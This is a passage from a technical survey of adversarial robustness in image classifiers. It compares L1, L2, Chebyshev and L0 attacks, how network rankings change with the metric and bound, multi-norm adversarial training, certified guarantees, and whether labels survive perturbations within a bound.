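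Implementation details can weaken an attack. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes were too small for the perturbation to reach the edge of the ball, so the effective bound was well below the stated one. For T steps under an L2 bound of ε, they set the step size to 2ε/√T, which is a fifth of the bound for 100 steps. For L1 and Chebyshev distance, their code shrinks the whole perturbation instead of projecting it exactly. Under a Chebyshev bound, this needlessly reduces entries that were already small enough.

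Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the Chebyshev attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They take this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, although the attack could still miss isolated points that gradients do not lead to.

### The effect of image size

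A Chebyshev attacker gains a little from every coordinate, so larger images might be easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect on a linear score would grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, d, if the average size of the weights stayed the same.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the entries of the loss gradient tend to shrink as the number of inputs, d, grows. If a typical entry has size g, the L1 norm of the gradient is about dg, and a Chebyshev attack that changes each input by at most ε raises the loss by about εdg. Robustness at every image size would therefore require g to shrink at least as fast as 1/d. But researchers usually draw a network's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and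 the rise in the loss grows like ε√d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, but the predicted effect is only 7 times as large.

The same growth appears under other norms if the bound increases with image size to keep the change per pixel constant, $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. The paper proves the result for untrained networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The result otherwise depends very little on the architecture, though the proof does not cover residual networks, whose connections skip layers.

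Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images. They copied pixels to go from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Training on attacked images reduced the growth and eventually removed it, with some loss of accuracy. The attacks used a bound of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one grey level, so the experiment supports the theory mainly for very small changes.

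Enlarged images don't have to be harder to defend. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then run the small-image network on the result. The average of changes no larger than ε is also no larger than ε, so this network would be exactly as robust under a Chebyshev bound as the small-image network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use enlarged MNIST digits to argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifiers, since higher resolution should make images easier to recognise. The averaging example is compatible with both positions and rules out only the claim that high dimension alone makes robustness impossible.

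Researchers also dispute whether results for random weights explain anything about trained networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) argues that they do not. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) partly extends the results to training. It proves that a single gradient step of length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ can fool two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that random networks of constant depth have adversarial examples when the input dimension is high, but that those whose depth grows polynomially with the dimension probably have none, because their output is nearly constant whatever the input.

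*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear approximation. It computed the exact linear pieces that a network passes through along a line from an image, and found significantly more in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a function can pass through many pieces with similar slopes and remain almost straight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability very closely across differently trained networks, which would be surprising if these changes in slope mattered much.

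An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues supports the linear formula more directly. They attacked an ImageNet network while changing only a random subset of the input values. If the formula holds, an attacker limited to a tenth of the values needs ten times the Chebyshev bound for the same success, but only √10, or about 3.2, times the L2 bound. After they rescaled the bounds this way, the success curves for different subset sizes almost coincided. The rule worked less well for L1, where the attack depends mostly on the largest gradient entries, which a random subset may miss.

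In experiments, larger images are usually more vulnerable, but not always. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but that under most attacks it was also worse for very small images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, so that the subject matter stayed the same. Across varied architectures, L2 attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions to reach the same success rate. Aiming for a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion, and the extra amount also shrank as resolution rose. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

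### Norms between L1 and L2

Attackers can also use norms other than the three usual ones. For a linear classifier and any p above 1, the best perturbation changes coordinate i in proportion to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. In classifier A, the first weight is three times the size of the second, so the first coordinate changes three times as much as the second at p = 2, nine times as much at p = 1.5, and about 39 times as much at p = 1.3. As p approaches infinity, which is the Chebyshev case, the two changes become equal in size.

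Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how the choice of norm affects attacks on real networks. They wanted perturbations to be sparse, with most of the change in few pixels, and smooth, with similar changes in neighbouring pixels, because earlier work had linked both properties to attacks that people are less likely to notice. They tested nine networks on four image datasets, with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To make the norms comparable, they set each bound at the size that reduced a network's accuracy to a third of its normal value. They then scored the perturbations with two established measures of sparsity and three new measures of smoothness.

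Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5, with convolutional networks close to 1.3 and transformers typically higher and more variable. Attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image to fool adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training made sparse attacks much less effective.

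The low sparsity at p = 1 is partly an artefact. Duhme and colleagues had to use a different algorithm there, and for most networks it changed more pixels than the main algorithm did at p = 1.01. The best p also depends on how they combined their five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the tested range. They did not test Chebyshev attacks or have people judge the images.

### L1 attacks without large changes

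The L1 calculation suggests that an attacker needs large changes to a few values. Shirian and colleagues tested this by capping the change to any single value while keeping the L1 budget the same. The linear examples show how a cap could affect the L1 distance an attack needs. With a cap of 0.2, an attacker on classifier A has to move all four coordinates by 0.2, and the L1 distance rises from 0.367 to 0.8. For classifier B it stays at 0.55, because the attacker can spread the change over equally useful coordinates. For a network, the effect of a cap therefore depends on how quickly the gradient entries shrink after the largest few.

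The study ran three attacks on each of six ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, giving 18 settings. The main L1 budget was 4 for the two CIFAR datasets, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 bound, and 20 for ImageNet, also below the usual bounds. APGD-L1 is projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size, SLIDE updates only the values whose gradient entries are in the largest 1%, and FMN-L1 looks for the smallest successful perturbation. For each setting, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

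In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less met this standard. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The selection rule guaranteed that the attacks would keep at least 95% of their success, so the tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97% figure.

| Network | Attack | Chosen cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
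|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | APGD-L1 | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | APGD-L1 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

Two of these attacks succeeded more often with the cap. On ViT-B/16, a looser cap of 32/255 raised success to 78.75%. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped searches must have missed adversarial examples. The percentages of success retained therefore compare particular attack implementations and don't measure how much the cap reduces the number of vulnerable images. The capped version of SLIDE also used a different projection from the original.

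The results also show that attacks under different metrics can share adversarial examples, even though none of the usual balls contains another. The square of a perturbation's L2 length is at most its largest absolute entry times its L1 length. In the CIFAR-10 WideResNet row, the cap of 8/255 on each entry and the L1 budget of 4 therefore limit the L2 length to 0.354, below the usual bound of 0.5. Every successful perturbation in that row lies in the usual Chebyshev, L2 and L1 balls at once, and such perturbations exist for at least 93% of the images that the network classifies correctly. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, they exist for at least 85%.

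The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attack on another CIFAR-10 network and then trimmed the result to 16/255, APGD-L1 succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when the cap applied at every step. FMN-L1 succeeded on 3.8% with trimming and 91.9% with the cap at every step. FMN-L1 looks for perturbations that only just cross the boundary, so trimming probably pulls most of them back. Success also depends on how the attack distributes its budget. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) directed a capped L1 budget towards pixels with large gradients, which raised success by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over comparable attacks.

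Results for adversarially trained networks were more varied. On a network trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 kept 96.55% of its success with a cap of 32/255, but it had succeeded on only 8.65% of images without the cap. On a network trained against L1, L2 and Chebyshev attacks together, it needed a looser cap of 64/255 to meet the 95% standard. On two networks trained against Chebyshev attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it failed the standard under every cap. Training may have made these two networks resistant to small changes, leaving large ones as the L1 attacker's best option. But SLIDE met the standard on the same ImageNet network with a cap of only 4/255, so the need for large changes may come from the attack as much as from the network.

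## How verdicts on the same networks change with the metric and the bound

Researchers usually compare robust networks by their robust accuracy at a standard bound under one metric. A network that scores well this way can fail almost completely under another metric, and the ranking of two networks can reverse as the bound grows.

### One network under several metrics

RobustBench ranks networks separately under Chebyshev and L2 distance, each at one fixed bound. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD that use different measures of how wrong the network's answer is. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack.

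RobustBench has no ranking for L1 or L0, so a network can rank first there without being tested against attacks that concentrate on a few pixels. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published networks under all four metrics, using 1,000 images for each network and metric. They label the 20 CIFAR-10 networks C1 to C20 and the ten ImageNet networks I1 to I10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual bounds, along with the first author of the work each network comes from.

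| Network | Trained against | Chebyshev | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (Cui) | Chebyshev | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| C6 (Gowal) | Chebyshev | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| C10 (Rade) | Chebyshev | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| C11 (Rade) | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 (Jiang) | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 (Maini) | L1, L2 and Chebyshev | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| C16 (Zhong) | L0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
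| I1 (Chen) | Chebyshev | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| I2 (Debenedetti) | Chebyshev | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| I4 (Singh) | Chebyshev | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% |

C4 is almost twice as robust as C8 under Chebyshev distance but only a fifth as robust under L1. C4 is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks trained against Chebyshev attacks. Excluding one that scored zero under all three metrics, these networks scored between 51.0% and 67.8% under Chebyshev distance and between 4.7% and 16.5% under L1, an average fall of about 50 percentage points.

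C10 and C11 allow a closer comparison because they come from the same paper and both use ResNet-18. The one trained against L2 attacks scored 13.5 points lower under Chebyshev distance and 37.8 points higher under L1 than the one trained against Chebyshev attacks. C11 also scores higher than C9 in every column, although C9 was trained against all three kinds of attack. So the training norm is only one of several influences on the scores, and a later training method can matter more.

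On ImageNet, several networks trained against Chebyshev attacks also do badly under L2, partly because of the choice of bounds. Changing every value by the full Chebyshev bound produces a change whose L2 length is 3.5 times the L2 bound on CIFAR-10 but only twice the L2 bound on ImageNet, so the L2 bound is more demanding on ImageNet. This cannot explain why I4 keeps 34.3% while I1 keeps 6.5%. Architecture plausibly explains part of the difference, since I2 is a vision transformer and I4 comes from a study of which architectures and training recipes carry robustness over to other metrics.

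*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a smaller gap for ten RobustBench models, whose accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below their Chebyshev accuracy. Some gap is expected, because accuracy under the worst of several norms can never be higher than accuracy under the Chebyshev norm alone. The report also found that models trained against Chebyshev attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

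### Replacing the single bound with a curve

AutoAttack tests whether each image can be changed within one fixed bound so that the network misclassifies it. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the nearest misclassified input and return its distance from the original image. Together, these distances give the estimated robust accuracy at every bound.

No single attack finds the shortest distance for every image, so they combined several:

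1. They ran a pool of attacks on every network, with random restarts and with runs aimed at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels.
2. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any attack had found. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest that the pool can produce.
3. They used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each step, the extra queries went to the attack that brought the curve closest to the frontier per query spent.
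4. They checked the resulting combinations, of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, on the other 13 networks.

At the usual L2 bounds, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 of those networks, and it lowered average robust accuracy by 1.5 points. The largest drop was on an ImageNet network, I3, from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under Chebyshev distance, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. These differences are small compared with the 50-point falls between metrics, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain those falls.

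To rank networks without choosing a reference ε, the study compares each network's curve with an ideal curve, the defence frontier. For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that any network in the set achieves. A network's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

The area has a simple meaning. An image with minimum distance r counts as robust at every bound from zero up to r, so it adds r/n to the area, where n is the number of images. The whole area is therefore the average minimum distance:

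$$\int_0^{\infty} \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i),$$

where ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at ε. Take the five images from the first section, with distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20 steps of 1/255. Their average is 7.2. Suppose that a second network has a distance of 6 for all five. At a bound of 4/255 the second network is far better, with 100% against 60%. At 8/255 it is far worse, with 0% against 40%. The frontier distances are 6, 6, 6, 9 and 20, which average 9.4, so the first network scores 77% and the second 64%.

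More than half of the first network's area comes from the single image at 20/255. Ranking by area avoids having to pick a bound, but it gives every bound equal weight, including bounds so large that the true label may change. An engineer who cares only about changes of up to 4/255 would be right to choose the second network.

The ranks of some CIFAR-10 networks out of 20, by area under the curve, are as follows:

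| Network | Trained against | Chebyshev | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | Chebyshev | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| C4 | Chebyshev | 2 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| C10 | Chebyshev | 9 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| C11 | L2 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and Chebyshev | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| C8 | L1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C16 | L0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

None of the five best networks under Chebyshev distance is among the five best under any of the other metrics. The ImageNet rankings agree much better. I2, I3, I4, I9 and I10 are the five best under L0, L1 and L2, and four of them are also among the five best under Chebyshev distance. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against Chebyshev attacks, so this agreement is weak evidence about networks trained in other ways.

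### Rankings that depend on the bound

Two networks' curves cross when one is more accurate under small perturbations and the other under large ones. At the usual L2 bound of 0.5, C19, a network by Wang and colleagues trained against Chebyshev attacks, keeps 71.1% accuracy, while C9 keeps 58.9%. At larger bounds C9 does better, and the total area under its curve is slightly larger.

Scionis and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack ranking at ten bounds. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places across those bounds. Under Chebyshev distance, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. Rank changes exaggerate some of the differences, because a swap between networks with nearly equal scores changes the ranks as much as a real reversal does. At the usual bound, for example, I3, I9 and I10 score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. With 1,000 test images, the 0.1-point gap between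 I3 and I9 is one image.

Under Chebyshev distance, the study reports only one pair of networks whose order reverses beyond the usual bound, I1 and I3 on ImageNet, but its scores suggest there are more. At 8/255, C6 trails C4 by 1.2 points under the 12,000-query attacks, yet the area under C6's curve is nearly 5% larger, so C6 must be ahead at some other bound, most plausibly a larger one. Still, mostly the same CIFAR-10 networks lead under Chebyshev distance at 8/255 and over the whole curve, so for these networks the choice of metric changes the verdict more than the choice of bound does.

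Curves also allow a test to be stopped early. More queries can only lower a curve, by revealing nearer adversarial examples. After 4,000 queries, C9's Chebyshev curve already lies entirely below C6's curve after 12,000, so the study rejects C9 without running the remaining queries. C6 does better under that test, but the test can't establish which network is more robust, because C6's curve is also an overestimate that a stronger attack might lower further.

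### Distances for individual images

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used proofs instead of attacks to measure distances. For each image, they searched for the critical ε, the largest Chebyshev bound within which a verification program could prove that no adversarial example exists. They searched among 200 bounds between 0.001 and 0.399 and allowed up to an hour for each proof. They tested 12 normally trained MNIST networks, each on up to 100 training and 100 test images, and left out images that the network already misclassified.

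Here too, which network was more robust depended on the bound. At a bound of 0.012, a value common in verification research, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. The second network had the highest median distance of all 12 networks, but a handful of fragile images put it behind at small bounds.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so its average lies above its median, and a few very robust images can raise a network's rank by average distance. An earlier study that used approximate distances had reported that some networks' distances follow a normal distribution. The statistical test that Bosman and colleagues used cannot confirm a log-normal shape, and with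 about 100 images per network it could miss moderate departures from one. Most of their adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution.

They also found that how fragile an image is depends on the network. On test images, the rank correlation between two networks' distances averaged 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was lowest, at 0.13, for the pair that swapped places between 0.012 and 0.04. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore be robust on quite different images, which matters if some images are more important than others.

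### Why robustness under one metric can cost robustness under another

Linear classifiers show how the conflict arises. Suppose inputs are measured from a uniform mid-grey image, with one class at u = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the other at −u. The first pixel carries a strong signal and the other three carry weak ones. The table gives distances for three classifiers that all separate the classes, calculated with the formulas from the previous section.

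| Weights | Chebyshev distance to the boundary | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| (4, 1, 1, 1) | 0.271 | **0.436** | 0.475 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.175 | 0.350 | **0.700** |

Each classifier is the best possible linear one under the metric in bold, and no linear classifier is best under all three. A Chebyshev attacker with a bound of 0.2 can reverse every weak pixel at once, so a classifier does better against it by ignoring the weak pixels. An L1 attacker has to divide a limited total change among the pixels, so the weak pixels are useful extra evidence and relying on the first pixel alone is dangerous.

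The table fits the pattern in C4 and C8, although neural networks are not linear. Training against Chebyshev attacks rewards keeping the total size of the gradient entries small, but it doesn't separately limit the largest entry, which is the one an L1 attacker uses. Training against L1 attacks limits the largest entry, but many small entries can still add up to a large total.

Soon after adversarial training became the standard defence, researchers noticed that a network could be robust under one metric but not others. In 2018, Schott and colleagues examined the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against Chebyshev attacks and found it robust only under that metric. Their alternative withstood L0, L2 and Chebyshev attacks to some extent, but it worked only on MNIST. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh showed that increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness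 to another. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, describe the same tension between Chebyshev and L2 robustness.

The size of the loss depends on the bounds. In their 2019 paper on provable robustness, Croce and Hein cite several studies as finding that networks trained against Chebyshev attacks are no more robust than normal ones under other norms, but their own results are more favorable to Chebyshev training. On CIFAR-10, at an L1 bound of 2, attacks raised a normally trained network's error to 61.0% and a Chebyshev-trained one's to 39.6%. The Chebyshev-trained network did worse than the normal one under L1 only on German traffic signs, with 64.0% error against 60.5%. The CIFAR-10 bound was a sixth of the now usual 12, and attacks can miss adversarial examples, so these results are compatible with the near-total failures at 12. They still show that Chebyshev training can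 give some protection against small L1 perturbations.

### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train against all the relevant attacks. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss at the worst perturbation in one ball. Multi-norm training takes the worst perturbation in any of several balls:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

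Union accuracy is the share of images on which every attack in every norm fails. It can be no higher than the lowest accuracy under any single norm, and it is lower than that if attacks in different norms succeed on different images.

Tramèr and Boneh's version of this training runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. Multi steepest descent instead compares the norms at every step of a single attack. Both methods compute perturbations for several norms on every batch of images. Picking one norm at random for each batch takes less computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues chose randomly between L1 and Chebyshev attacks in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). Training one large network this way took 52 hours, about the same as training against either norm alone.

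The purpose of that paper was to compare optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, but its results also separate the effects of the training norms. These figures are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and tested at 8/255, 0.5 and 12:

| Trained against | No attack | Chebyshev | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
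| Chebyshev | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L1 and Chebyshev | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

Adding L1 attacks to Chebyshev training lowered accuracy under Chebyshev distance by five points and raised union accuracy fivefold. The network's L2 accuracy was within a point of the L2-trained network's, although it never trained on L2 attacks. Its union accuracy was only half a point below its Chebyshev accuracy, so nearly every image it misclassified under an L1 or L2 attack was also misclassified under a Chebyshev attack.

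Chebyshev training does not always make accuracy collapse under L1. Yan and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, in the same way against Chebyshev attacks alone, and its accuracy was 30.97% under Chebyshev distance and 32.59% under L1. Adding L1 attacks to its training raised union accuracy only from 28.10% to 29.62%. The transformer was much less accurate overall, at about 65% without an attack, but its L1 result fits those on ImageNet, where the transformer I2 was far more accurate under L1 than I1.

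A network can also lose multi-norm robustness during training. A larger convolutional network, trained on L1 and Chebyshev attacks with the newer Muon optimiser, reached a union accuracy of 39.15% at its best. By the end of training, its L1 accuracy had dropped from 47.68% to 11.10%, while its Chebyshev accuracy had fallen by only about two points. Testing only under Chebyshev distance would have missed most of this loss.

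Union figures from different papers are comparable only if all the bounds match. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlated weights to an existing multi-norm method and reported results at two sets of CIFAR-10 bounds:

| Bounds (Chebyshev, L2, L1) | Chebyshev | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

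The networks are least robust to L1 attacks at the first set of bounds and most robust to them at the second. The union accuracy of 37.5% looks worse than the 40.37% in Yan and colleagues' table, but Jin and colleagues allowed L2 perturbations three times as long. The bounds can also change the gap between two methods. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method trails Tramèr and Boneh's method by one point at the first set (55.4% against 56.4%) and by ten points at the second (25.5% against 35.6%).

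In other recent work, Wang and colleagues train a separate copy of a network for each task, such as handling Chebyshev attacks, L2 attacks or unchanged images, so that one set of weights doesn't have to serve every norm throughout training. They regularly average the copies' weights into a shared network and restart the copies from it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep some of the specialisation in the final network. They start with one network trained against L1 attacks and another trained against Chebyshev attacks, then find a curved path between their weights along which networks remain robust. Networks near each end best resist the attacks used to train that end, while L2 robustness peaks in between. They take several networks from the path as experts and train a router to choose among them for each input. Because an attacker can try to make the router choose the wrong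 expert, they exclude experts that do very badly under any norm. Union accuracy rose by 2.37 percentage points over the best competing method on CIFAR-100 and by 2.13 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

### A guarantee for every norm from L1 to Chebyshev

All these union figures come from attacks and may be too high. In 2019, Croce and Hein set out to prove robustness in several norms at once. On all four of their datasets, the L1 and Chebyshev attacks returned adversarial examples that did not overlap. Croce and Hein concluded that robustness in the union of the balls would be much harder to achieve than robustness in a single ball.

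The two balls may still have adversarial examples in common, even though the ones the attacks returned did not overlap. A Chebyshev attack usually changes most values by the full amount allowed. On CIFAR-10 the Chebyshev bound was 2/255 and the L1 bound was 2. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives an L1 length of 24, which is 12 times the L1 bound. Such a perturbation lies outside the L1 ball whether or not a shorter one would also have fooled the network. The capped L1 attacks in the previous section found perturbations that lay in all the usual balls at once.

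On MNIST, all the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack happened to be inside the Chebyshev ball. Yet a network certified on over 95% of images for the Chebyshev ball was certified on none for the L2 ball, because a proof has to cover every point in the ball and parts of the L2 ball lie outside the Chebyshev ball.

The proof method of Croce and Hein uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Around an image x there is a region with flat sides in which the network computes a single linear function. Let ρ₁ be the L1 distance from x to the nearest flat surface that is either a side of this region or a decision boundary of that linear function, and let ρ∞ be the Chebyshev distance to the nearest such surface. A flat surface that stays outside both balls also stays outside the shape obtained by stretching a skin around the two of them. That shape contains a sizeable ball for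 every norm in between. If the network classifies x correctly, its minimum adversarial distance under Lp, for any p between 1 and infinity, is therefore at least

$$\frac{\rho_1}{\left(\rho_1/\rho_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where α is the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. When that ratio is a whole number, the formula reduces to $\rho_1^{1/p}\,\rho_\infty^{1-1/p}$, which for L2 is $\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_\infty}$. With ρ₁ = 2 and ρ∞ = 2/255, every L2 perturbation shorter than 0.125 is harmless. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

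To increase these distances, they added a training penalty that pushes the nearest flat surfaces away from each training image in both metrics. On CIFAR-10, at bounds of 2/255, 0.1 and 2, the resulting network had a proven union accuracy of 35.4%, and attacks showed that the true figure was at most 36.2%. The best rival method had a proven figure of 2%. However, the network's ordinary accuracy was only 53.0%, compared with 72.9% for a network trained against Chebyshev attacks. That second network kept 47.5% accuracy under every attack in the union, but the verification methods could not certify any of its images.

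## Whether inputs within the bound keep their true label

Every robust accuracy quoted so far assumes that the original image's label stays correct everywhere in the ball. If O(x) is the label that people would give to x, the assumption is

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; O(x') = O(x).$$

Where it fails, a network can lose credit for a right answer or gain credit for a wrong one.

### Undetectable changes, unchanged content and unchanged labels

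Researchers often justify a bound by calling the changes within it imperceptible. That word can stand for three different claims:

- Undetectable: people cannot tell that anybody has altered the image.
- Same content: the image still shows people the same things, even if they notice the alteration.
- Same label: the correct answer to the classification question has not changed.

The definition requires only that the label stay the same. Adding visible grain to a photograph of a cat alters the image detectably but leaves its content and label unchanged. Recolouring the cat from grey to ginger changes the content too, but the label "cat" is still correct.

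An undetectable change usually preserves an image's label, but not always. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial training, points out that anyone can turn one image into any other by blending their pixels. If someone blends a cat into a dog in 255 steps, no value has to move by more than one grey level at a time. Nobody could see a single step, yet at some point people stop calling the picture a cat. The assumption that inputs within the bound keep their true label therefore cannot hold for every possible image. It can hold in tests only because they start from real photographs, most of which are far from such borderlines.

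For some tasks, the label does not depend on appearance. A picture made by an image generator is still AI-generated after someone covers it in noise.

### Similar images that lie far apart

Two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. An idealised handwritten 1 might be a white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels from white to black and another 20 from black to white, so the Chebyshev distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible.

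Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares how well the norms work for "propagating labels", or extending a known label to nearby images. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The table compares one of these pairs with the shifted stroke and with a digit whose pixels all change by 0.25, the MNIST bound Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014.

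| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a 7 to a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Stroke moved by one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.25 | 784 | 196 | 7 | 0.25 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the 9 is closer to the 7 than a noisy copy of the 7 is. Only the Chebyshev distance puts the noisy copy closer. Goodfellow prefers it for this reason, but adds that L0 and L1 do better in other examples. The Chebyshev distance fails on the shifted stroke, which it places as far away as a different digit.

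Photographs can also keep their true label far outside the bound. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) compared two 32-by-32 images, a dog and a horse, with versions that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 bound, and the Chebyshev distance was at least 0.87, or 222 grey levels. People would still call the images a dog and a horse. Any bound small enough to be useful excludes such images, so robustness within it is no evidence that a network classifies them correctly.

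### Images within a bound that people misread

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether closeness is sufficient for similarity. They recruited 399 people in the United States and ran a separate study for each of three metrics. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels, and belonged to one of three groups. The first group saw unaltered images, the second saw adversarial examples designed to fool a network but not people, and the third saw images designed to fool both. Because the groups were separate, nobody compared an altered image with its original.

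The researchers attacked two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust. For L0, one of the researchers edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For L2 and Chebyshev distance, they used gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 that also controlled SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure. Under the same bound, they raised SSIM to avoid misleading people and lowered it to mislead them. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

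| Metric | Size of the change | Unaltered | Designed to fool only the network | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (MNIST) | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Chebyshev (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

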